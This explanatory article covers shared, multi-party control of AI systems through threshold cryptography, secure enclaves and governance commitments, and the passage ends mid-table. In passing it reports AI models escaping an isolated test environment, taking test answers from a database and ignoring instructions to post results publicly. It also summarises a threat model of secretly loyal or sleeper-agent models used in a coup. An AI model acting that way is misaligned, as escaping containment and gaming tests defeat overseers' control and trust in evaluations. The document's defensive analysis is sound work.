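# Distributed Trust and Shared Control of AI Systems

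## What one party can do alone with an AI system

Under shared control, important actions on an AI system, such as copying the model, changing it, running it for a new purpose or shutting it down, need the participation of several separate parties. Most AI systems today work differently. A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers adjusted in training until the model responds as its developer wants. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model and choose its settings. Unilateral control is the ability of one person or organisation to run, change, copy or stop an AI system without anyone else's consent.

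The idea of dividing such power is older than AI. Banks have long required two employees to open a vault, and in 1979 cryptographers found how to split a secret among several people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Andrew Critch and David Krueger, 2020) brought the idea into research on advanced AI. It sorts problems by the numbers of people and AI systems involved, and treats several people directing one system as a separate case. One research direction it proposes for that case is "shareable execution control", which means ways for a group to decide jointly whether a system runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) includes the shared governance of models among its unsolved technical problems. Both papers are research agendas, and neither describes a finished system.

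### Where one party can act alone

Seven actions matter most. In the descriptions below, "system prompt" means the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and "logs" means the records of what people and programs have done on a computer system.

| Action | Who can usually do it alone | Can others undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | An employee or intruder who can read the files | No, once a copy has left the developer's machines |
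| Running the model without safeguards | Staff with access to internal versions | They can end the access, but not reverse what the model has done |
| Altering the training | Engineers who control the data or code, and the executives who direct them | Only if they notice, and then usually by retraining |
| Editing the system prompt | Anyone with permission to change the live settings | Yes, quickly, once they notice |
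| Releasing the model | The developer's leadership | They can close an online service, but not recall published weights |
| Switching the model off | The developer, or the owner of the machines | Yes, if the weights survive |
| Deleting logs | A system administrator | No, unless someone else holds a copy |

Some of these actions leave public traces. In 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed that someone had changed its system prompt because its answers changed. Other actions happen entirely inside a company. Researchers who test a model for dangerous abilities often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the public product's refusals and filters. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a July 2026 news article in Transformer, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without guardrails, escaped from their isolated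 environment during a test of hacking ability. They broke into a database that held the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The models acted against their developer's wishes, but an employee with the same access could deliberately direct such a model at a target or give its weights to a foreign government.

Unilateral control also has legitimate uses. Another internal model ignored instructions and posted its test results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI took the model down, added safeguards and later returned it to internal use. No law required this. If OpenAI had needed the consent of four other organisations, the model might have run for longer.

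### Key holders, thresholds and collusion

Suppose five parties have a stake in one model. A developer trained it, and a cloud operator owns the machines it runs on. An independent evaluator tests it for dangerous abilities, a government regulator enforces the law, and a charitable foundation with no commercial interest represents the public. If each party has its own staff, computers and passwords, an intruder who takes over one gains no access to the others. Each party is then a separate trust domain, a part of the system under its own administration.

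Whether two domains are separate depends on the threat. Two departments of one company may count as separate when the threat is an outside hacker with one stolen password, but not when it is a chief executive who can give orders to both.

Each of the five can become a key holder, a party that holds one share of a secret or one of the required approvals. The threshold is the number of key holders who must take part before anything happens. Under a three-of-five rule, any three can act together and any two can do nothing. The general form is t-of-n, with t the threshold and n the number of key holders. Two failures follow directly from this rule:

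- Collusion: t key holders secretly combine their shares or approvals outside the agreed procedure, and so act without the others.
- Lock-out: too few key holders are available or willing for a legitimate action to go ahead. This happens as soon as n − t + 1 of them are missing.

Those two numbers always add up to n + 1. Raising the threshold by one therefore means that abuse needs one more conspirator, and that one fewer absence is enough to block everything. For illustration, let each of the five parties have a 10 per cent chance of being willing to collude and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, all independently of one another. The binomial formula then gives these results:

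| Threshold | Chance that enough parties would collude | Chance of lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The table uses invented inputs and optimistically assumes that the parties are independent. If the cloud operator also owns a large part of the developer, the two may well collude or fail together, and a three-of-five rule would then give less protection than the table shows.

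Cryptographers also distinguish key holders by how they misbehave. A semi-honest party follows the procedure correctly but examines the data it handles. A cloud operator that runs the model as agreed but reads users' questions in memory is semi-honest. A malicious party departs from the procedure, for example by returning false results, running a different model or stopping halfway through. Protecting against malicious parties generally takes more work, because each party must also give the others a way to check that it did its part properly. Collusion is a separate matter, since two semi-honest parties can follow every step and still pool what they have seen.

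### A secret change by an insider

Shared control is meant to address several distinct failures of accountability, and a mechanism that helps with one may do nothing about another. In the most direct failure, an insider changes a model, its training or its settings without colleagues knowing.

Companies have been cautious about promising protection against insiders. Anthropic has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote in May 2025 so that its current security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) contains a much stronger standard for the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Developers should then restrict what insiders can do, including the chief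 executive. But Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. Its own plan is to log all critical development work centrally and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme case, how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They note that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that this has always limited what one person can do. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons development could remove the need for that cooperation.

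One way a party could act alone is by gaining exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. The number of leading developers may fall as costs rise, and developers already use their models internally for months before release. An executive could demand unmonitored access to the strongest version, citing productivity. If AI systems have replaced most of the researchers by then, few colleagues would be left to notice or object.

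The other route is a secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. For example, an executive at an AI company could instruct the AI systems that do its research to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on to their successors. An army might later buy one of these successors, test it, find nothing and deploy it. A coup would not require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

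There are serious doubts about this chain, several of which the paper raises. The systems it describes were far beyond those of April 2025. Researchers had already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but such deception was still basic and easy to detect. Inserting a loyalty into a prominent model also took so much technical work that someone would probably have noticed. Detection may improve as quickly as concealment. Competing developers with similar models could keep one another in check, so the paper considers the danger much greater where a single project leads. Armies also have strong reasons to be careful about arming autonomous machines.

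The early steps are more plausible than the last ones. An executive does not need an army to alter a model secretly, and one precondition has come closer to being met since the study appeared. By June 2026, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and access to the strongest capabilities for several independent parties. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards while seizing power. They have more hope for safeguards that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight and terms of service with technical enforcement.

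### A claim outsiders cannot check

A developer may state that it tested a model before using it, or that only ten people can read the weights. An outsider who cannot inspect the machines has only the developer's statement as evidence.

Legislation has done little about this so far. Of the three American state laws on frontier AI safety, only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026. It requires the largest developers to report, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. The reports go privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where a single science adviser reviews them. An earlier draft of the law would have made them public, but companies objected. The law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices that the reports describe. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer.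 Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is any good. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

### An approval nobody can be shown to have given

Organisations often take decisions in meetings, in chat messages and through shared accounts. When a release goes wrong, those involved may disagree about who approved what, and one of them may administer the machine that holds the record.

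Even clear rules about who decides can be hard for outsiders to check. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to safeguard its public mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve. An outsider who wanted to know whether the named people actually approved, when, and on what evidence would still depend on the company's own records. Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its procedures about once a year, but the reviewer presumably works largely from the same records.

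### A promise its maker can withdraw

Anthropic's policy is also the best-documented example of a safety promise that a company made and later withdrew. The first version, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards, and the company was to hold back any model that reached a level before its safeguards were in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, omits that commitment.

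The main reason given was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its test results were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Competitors and governments were unlikely to act on such evidence, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. No single company seemed able to put the strongest safeguards in place either. The research institute RAND had described its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible".

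Anthropic's remaining commitments are mostly conditional. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold. It has also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments.

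Critics objected less to Anthropic's new policy than to how the company had presented the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it would make later agreements harder to reach. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Neither man thought Anthropic should pause merely because an old document required it, and Mowshowitz credited the company for announcing the change before it broke the commitment in practice.

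Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, give a more favourable assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that the promise was never unconditional. The 2023 text allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it to cover competitors who were about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept. They still think the loss is real, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends deployment will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies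 without adopting the new reporting.

Anthropic could make the revision because no outside party has to agree to a change in the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. A veto held by the independent evaluator or the regulator would have prevented Anthropic from dropping the commitment alone, but also from correcting a mistaken one alone. Anthropic's defence of the revision is essentially that it faced this kind of lock-out, because a rule written in 2023 might have forced it into a pause that it believed would make the world less safe. Whether a veto would have been an improvement depends on whether one trusts the company's present judgement more than its earlier promise.

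Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. An April revision gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, so that management no longer decides those matters alone. In November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help to develop later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the new steps as voluntary and unilateral. He also called for legislation on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development, which would bind Anthropic and its competitors.

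## Splitting a key so that no one holds it

Anthropic could withdraw its commitment because nobody outside the company had to take part. Cryptography can make outside participation necessary for at least one action, opening an encrypted copy of a model's weights. Encryption turns a file into random-looking data, and only someone with the key, a secret number nearly 80 digits long, can turn it back. If only one person holds the key, that person can decide alone whether to open the file.

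Cutting the number into five blocks of about 16 digits and giving one to each party would be a poor remedy. Losing any block would make the file unreadable. Any four parties together would have only about 16 digits left to guess, and a large computer can try every possibility.

### Shamir's scheme

Shamir (1979) solved both problems in *How to Share a Secret*. His method divides a secret into n shares so that any t of them make it easy to compute, while t − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. The secret is the polynomial's constant term, which is its value at x = 0. A "dealer" chooses the other coefficients at random and gives each key holder one point on the curve as a share.

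Small numbers can illustrate a two-of-three case. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so 20 becomes 3. The secret is 5, and the dealer randomly draws a slope of 3, which gives f(x) = 5 + 3x. The shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14.

To recover the secret, the holders multiply each share by a known number and add the results. For holder i, this multiplier is the product of x_j / (x_j − x_i) over all the other participating holders j. It depends only on who takes part, so it can be public.

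| Holders | Calculation | Result modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 × 8 − 1 × 11 = 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 × 8 + 8 × 14 = 192 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 × 11 − 2 × 14 = 5 | 5 |

The multipliers in the middle row are 3/2 and −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 leaves a remainder of 1, so the two fractions become 10 and 8.

From a single share, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8. A secret of 5 would mean a slope of 3, and a secret of 12 a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to draw any slope, so holder 1 has learned nothing about the secret. More computing power would not help. The remainders are essential because with ordinary positive numbers, holder 1 would know that the secret was at most 8. Higher thresholds work the same way. Under a three-of-five rule, two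 shares and any guess at the secret fit exactly one parabola.

Each share is as long as the secret, so splitting a model's weights directly would give every holder a file as large as the model. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key is much more practical.

Shamir gave the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally and requires three executives for each signature, so a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices. If everyone must consent, each member has a veto that can paralyse the group, so he proposed choosing the threshold t and the group size n to let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. The scheme is still vulnerable at two points, because the dealer knows the whole secret at the start and the signing machine holds it briefly whenever three executives insert their cards.

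### Creating a key without a dealer

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), a widely used specification of shared signing, includes a version in which a dealer hands out the shares. The holders must trust the dealer to use good randomness, keep the secret confidential and delete it after handing out the shares. They can check that their shares fit together, because the dealer publishes a disguised form of each coefficient against which they can test their own points, but they cannot check that the dealer has deleted the secret. If the developer is the dealer, it could therefore give shares to five parties and secretly keep the key.

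Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each party draws its own random polynomial and sends every other party one point on it. Each then adds up the points it has received, including its own. Here three of the parties from the earlier example create a two-of-three key, again modulo 17:

| Party | Private polynomial | Value for developer (x = 1) | Value for evaluator (x = 2) | Value for regulator (x = 3) |
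|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 + 6x | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| Evaluator | 11 + x | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Regulator | 7 + 13x | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| Sum | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The three end up with the same shares as before, but nobody ever adds 4, 11 and 7 to get the secret. Any two could still recover it by pooling their shares, but no single party could have done so at any point. Full protocols add checks against a party that sends inconsistent values, or that waits to see the others' contributions and then picks its own to steer the result.

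### Decrypting without assembling the key

The second weak moment, when the shares are combined for use, can also be avoided. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is collecting designs for threshold schemes that do this. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties jointly carry out a cryptographic operation "without combining the private/secret key in any single place".

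Threshold decryption applies this to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the matching private key decrypts. A common design uses points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily add these points and multiply them by whole numbers. But when the whole number is as large as those used in practice, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover it from the original point and the result. The private key is a whole number s, and the public key is the point P = sB, where B is a fixed public point.

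1. The sender draws a random number r, attaches the point R = rB to the message, and uses the point rP to mask the contents.
2. Since rP = rsB = sR, whoever can calculate sR can remove the mask.
3. Each participating holder multiplies R by its own share and sends back the result.
4. The recipient combines the results with the same multipliers as in Shamir's scheme.

With the shares above, holders 1 and 2 would send 8R and 11R. The recipient calculates 2 × 8R − 11R = 5R, which is sR, without learning the number 5. It can open this message but needs the holders again for the next one. A malicious holder could send a wrong point, so the protocol can require each holder to attach a mathematical proof that it used its real share.

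To encrypt a large file, such as a set of weights, the sender uses a fresh conventional key (the "file key") and puts only that key through these steps. The private key never exists in one place, but the machine that opens the file does hold the whole file key.

### Signing an instruction together

The same approach works for digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but which require the private key to produce. A server might, for example, accept a new system prompt only if it has a valid signature. With a threshold signature, t of the n holders of key shares must take part in signing.

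FROST, which Connolly and colleagues describe in an internet document numbered RFC 9591, builds on the ordinary Schnorr signature. A lone Schnorr signer draws a one-time random number k and calculates R = kB. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message, which means reducing them to a fixed-length fingerprint, c. The signature consists of R and z = k + cs, and anyone can check that zB = R + cP. FROST divides both k and s among the participants, with a coordinator passing messages between them:

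1. In round one, each participant i draws two one-time secret numbers, d_i and e_i, and sends the coordinator the points d_iB and e_iB.
2. In round two, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of these points. Each participant checks that its own points are on the list.
3. Each participant hashes the public key, the message, the list and its own number to obtain a "binding factor", ρ_i. It does the same for the other participants, adds up all the terms d_iB + ρ_i(e_iB) to get R, and computes c as above.
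4. Each participant sends back z_i = d_i + ρ_ie_i + cλ_is_i, where s_i is its share and λ_i its multiplier from Shamir's scheme. It then deletes d_i and e_i.
5. The coordinator adds up the z_i to get z, and should check the finished signature before publishing it.

The procedure works because the terms λ_is_i add up to s, just as 2 × 8 − 11 gave 5. The binding factors tie each contribution to one message and one group of signers, which blocks a forgery attack that affected earlier designs. Signers must never reuse their one-time numbers, because the other participants could then calculate the share of anyone who did.

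An attacker who controls the coordinator and t − 1 of the holders cannot forge a signature. Disrupting signing is much easier, because a single participant can spoil an attempt by sending a wrong value or not answering. The coordinator can identify a wrong value by testing each contribution separately, then start again without whoever sent it, provided that t willing holders remain. Connolly and colleagues mention an additional protocol, ROAST, that lets signing continue despite such participants.

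The combined signature looks like one from a single signer, so existing software can verify it, but it does not show which holders took part or whether any of them thought about the decision. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants check each message before signing, rather than sign whatever the coordinator sends. A regulator that connects its share to an automatic approval program has given up most of its say over a model's release, even though its share is still used to produce the signature.

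### Refreshing the shares

A key may have to last for years, which could give an intruder time to steal its shares one by one. Brandão and Peralta call an attacker who moves from party to party in this way "mobile". The standard defence is to replace the shares regularly while leaving the key unchanged.

The holders refresh their shares by adding a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. In the two-of-three example, they might add 4x to 5 + 3x, which gives 5 + 7x. Modulo 17, the shares change from 8, 11 and 14 to 12, 2 and 9. Any two new shares still give 5, but a thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gets 2 × 8 − 2 = 14 instead. In practice, every holder contributes such a polynomial, so nobody knows the total change. The public key stays the same, and nobody has to re-encrypt the weights.

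Refreshing helps only if the intruder collects fewer than t shares between one refresh and the next, and if the holders delete their old shares. Deletion matters most when an organisation leaves the group. A related procedure can give its successor a new share, but t former holders who kept their old shares could still open the file together.

### NIST's work on threshold cryptography

Shamir's scheme is almost half a century old, but official standards for using split keys are still some way off. RFC 9591 represents the consensus of a research group and states that it is not a standard. NIST's notes on threshold versions of Schnorr-type signatures are a draft from August 2022 that it has not finalised.

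In March 2025, NIST (2025) published a second draft of its call for threshold schemes and asked for comments. Regenscheid (2025), in *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups*, then told participants that a lapse in government funding had delayed the planned workshop and the first deadline until 2026. The final call, published on 20 January 2026, covers signing, encryption and decryption, key generation, and more experimental techniques.

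Teams must first submit a short plan, called a preview. NIST reports receiving 26, 10 and 24 previews in three rounds, the last of which included talks in September and October 2026. The proposals include FROST and several schemes for threshold decryption and distributed key generation. Teams then submit a full package with a specification, open-source code and performance measurements. The call had set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for these packages, but by late November NIST had still not confirmed a date. NIST expects to publish a first report on the submissions in about 2027, and that report may recommend further work without making anything a standard.

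Brandão and Peralta require each team to prove that its scheme keeps the key secret and its signatures unforgeable even when some parties are malicious. Teams need only discuss how they would refresh shares or replace a compromised party, which is a significant omission for long-lived secrets such as model weights.

Quantum computers are another reason to wait for the results. The security of FROST and the decryption method described above depends on the difficulty of a problem that a large quantum computer could solve. NIST plans by 2035 to disallow its existing signature and public-key encryption standards that have this weakness. Someone who copies an encrypted model today could store it and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists. Three teams have proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard designed to resist quantum attack, and others have proposed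 quantum-resistant decryption. None of these designs has yet been through NIST's public analysis.

### A model under a three-of-five key

Suppose the developer, the cloud operator, the evaluator, the regulator and the foundation generate a key together under a three-of-five rule. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a file key, encrypts the file key with the group's public key, and deletes the unencrypted copies of both. When the cloud operator wants to load the model, its machine sends a request to all five. Once three approve and send their partial results, the machine recovers the file key and decrypts the weights.

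The computation is negligible, since the holders process only a few dozen bytes however large the model is. Coordinating the holders is harder. A service that runs on thousands of machines restarts some of them every day, and three separate organisations would have to answer each request, day or night. They would probably automate routine approvals, which would make the check only as good as the rules in their software.

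Now let each holder have a 10 per cent chance of losing its share to an intruder, independently of the others. The sums are the same as for collusion in the earlier example. The chance that exactly three fall is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent, and the cases of four and five bring it to 0.86 per cent. Lock-out is equally likely if each holder is unavailable at the same rate. The table compares this rule with a single holder and with a rule under which the developer must always take part:

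| Who must take part | Chance that an intruder gets enough shares | Chance of lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder with the whole key | 10% | 10% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| The developer and any 2 of the other 4 | 0.52% | 10.3% |

A two-of-five key has an 8.1 per cent chance of being stolen, which makes it only slightly safer than a key with a single holder, because an intruder has five targets and needs only two. It would also let the developer and its cloud operator act without anyone else. Requiring all five holders almost rules out theft but would block two in five legitimate requests. Requiring three of five makes both theft and blocked requests more than ten times less likely than with a single holder, as long as the holders do not share a weakness that could expose several of them at once.

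The last row of the table addresses the risk that, under a plain three-of-five rule, the evaluator, the regulator and the foundation could decrypt the weights against the developer's wishes if they obtained the encrypted file. Few companies would accept that. The holders can prevent it by writing the key as the sum of two random numbers. The developer holds one, and the other four holders share the second under a two-of-four rule. This gives the developer a veto, but it also makes the developer's absence the main cause of lock-out. Brandão and Peralta allow for such arrangements and note that the rule need not be a simple threshold.

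Refreshing the shares matters more the longer a key is in use. If the 10 per cent risk applies to each year and the shares never change, each holder has a 41 per cent chance of losing its share within five years, and the chance that an intruder collects three rises to 33 per cent. With a yearly refresh that also removes any intruder from the holders' systems, the chance that an intruder collects three within five years is about 4 per cent.

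Lock-out is temporary if absent holders return, but it becomes permanent if three of the five lose or destroy their shares. Nobody can then open the file, and the developer has to train the model again. Backup copies of the shares reduce this risk but give thieves more copies to steal.

All these figures assume that five separate organisations control the five shares. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) looked at companies that safeguard customers' cryptocurrency. Many split the signing key across several tamper-resistant devices, which sign jointly so that none ever holds the whole key. But a single company installs and maintains all the devices, and customers cannot check how it set them up, so the protection depends on the company having been honest at the start. Renting machines from several cloud providers does not solve the problem if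 one developer has the passwords to all of them. A company that locks itself out of its own devices gains some protection against later intruders but can no longer fix bugs in their software.

The same problem is worse with an AI developer, because it has the weights before anyone encrypts them. Even if the regulator confirms that its own share of the key works, it cannot rule out that an engineer kept an unencrypted copy of the weights from the last day of training.

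### After decryption

Even if the developer deletes every other copy, the key controls only decryption. The machine must hold the weights in memory to run the model, and whoever controls the machine, in the example the cloud operator, can normally read them there. The operator needs two other holders for the first legitimate request, but afterwards it can copy the weights, run them elsewhere or alter them without asking anyone. Refreshing the shares or changing the key does not affect existing copies. The split key also does not restrict what the operator does with the running model, such as giving it a new system prompt.

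The method is therefore most useful for models in storage, including backups, older versions and models that a developer has decided not to deploy. A thief who takes the disks can't read the models, and an employee with full access to the storage system still needs the other holders to decrypt them. A split key on its own helps mainly against theft, which Reuel and colleagues treat as a separate open problem from shared governance.

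The holders can extend this protection to a running model in two ways. They can release the file key only to a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read. Or they can keep the weights themselves in shares and run the model on those shares using secure multi-party computation, so that no machine ever holds the complete weights.

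## Releasing weights only to attested hardware

When the holders of a split key help the cloud operator load a model, the operator's machine then has a readable copy of the weights. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the copy problem, in which whoever receives information gains control over its use. The holders can avoid this by sending their key shares only to a secure enclave, and only after checking which program runs there.

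Large models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), so the protection must cover these chips too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how current hardware does this. Intel's TDX encrypts the memory of an entire virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with keys that the operator's system software never has. It also detects attempts to alter that memory. AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts data moving between the chips.

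### The release, step by step

Under the three-of-five rule from the earlier example, loading a model would go as follows:

1. The cloud operator starts an enclave containing the agreed program. The weights are still encrypted.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads. This fingerprint is the "measurement", and changing a single character of the program would produce a different one.
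3. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave.
4. Each key holder sends a random number. The processor signs a statement that ties together this number, the measurement, its own firmware version and the enclave's public key. The signed statement is the attestation. The GPU produces a second one about itself.
5. Each holder checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers' keys, that the measurement matches the code it agreed to, and that the firmware has no known flaws. The random number proves that nobody is replaying an old attestation.
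6. A satisfied holder encrypts its share with the enclave's public key and sends it. The operator passes the message on but cannot read it.
7. With three shares, the program rebuilds the file key, decrypts the weights and starts the model. Shutting down the enclave erases its memory, so the next start needs the holders again.

The holders can also use threshold decryption and send the enclave partial decryptions instead of their key shares. Someone who later breaks into the enclave then gets only that one model, not every model the developer encrypted for the group.

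### What the holders have approved

The holders who send their shares approve a particular program on a particular kind of hardware, but not each later use of it. If the program accepts any question, an employee of the developer can still use the model to hack a target, even though they cannot take the weights. The measurement also covers only the software present at the start. If the program reads its system prompt from an ordinary settings file, whoever controls that file can change the prompt without changing the measurement.

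The holders can demand a stricter program. It might accept a new system prompt only with a valid threshold signature, refuse all commands to train the model further, send the evaluator a record of every session, or erase the key after 30 days. Each rule depends on the code that enforces it, so somebody on the holders' side has to read that code. They also need to confirm that the measurement matches the source code they read, which they can do using published code hashes.

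Even a small bug fix changes the program's measurement, so the operator needs three approvals before it can run the corrected version. The holders could avoid this work by accepting any program the developer has signed, but the developer could then replace the program with one that copies out the weights.

### Who approves in existing systems

OpenMined, which develops software for working with private data, has tested joint approval with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. A developer does not want to give an evaluator its weights, and the evaluator may not want to reveal its test questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how Anthropic and the Institute ran a test while keeping the weights and questions confidential.

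Each side first provided a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the test and submitted the code with rules on its inputs, outputs and running conditions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The test ran in an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, consisting of an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The enclave received the model and the questions, ran the code, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

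This is shared control under a two-of-two rule, and it goes further than the key release described above because the two parties approved one specific use of the model and the enclave did nothing else. The trial was very small. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the results, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and agreeing on the test. A real evaluation would have far more code to review, and the developer would also want to hide the model's architecture, which the researcher in the trial could see.

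The participants relied on Microsoft and Nvidia to check the attestations. Anyone can run such a service, but its users have to trust whoever runs it. If the regulator and the foundation both let the cloud operator check attestations for them, the operator in effect decides when they release their shares.

A proof of concept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security gave control to a single party. A "custodian" owns a model and leases it to a "borrower", who runs it on its own machines. The enclave hides the weights from the borrower, reports how much computing is done and contains an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) suggests that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way. An ally that came to depend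 on such a model could suddenly lose it if the custodian alone decided to switch it off. Requiring a threshold signature for the off-switch would prevent that, but the demonstration did not include one. The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and the institute warned that certain hardware attacks needed attention before anyone deployed the system.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a commercial enclave-based service introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The design in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that only the user can see the data, that even Apple's staff cannot see it during processing, and that the servers keep nothing afterwards. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The device acts much like a key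 holder, checking the attestation and withholding the data if the check fails.

All these devices follow a list that Apple writes. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers can download each release, check the log of releases and run the software on their own computers. They can publicise a problem but cannot veto a release. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) notes that Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved. The service protects users' data from both companies' staff, but Apple alone decides which model runs and what it does.

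### The cost in speed

Developers are more likely to accept enclaves if models run almost as fast inside them as outside. In recent measurements, enclaves reduced a GPU's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third, depending on the software and the workload.

For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith rented one H100 in Google's cloud and sent it requests at a fixed rate. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 with different software settings. For *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues swapped several models in and out of an H100's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares enclaves on ordinary processors with those on GPUs. The table shows how much throughput (output per second) each GPU lost when the researchers switched on its protection.

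| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Answering requests of various sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
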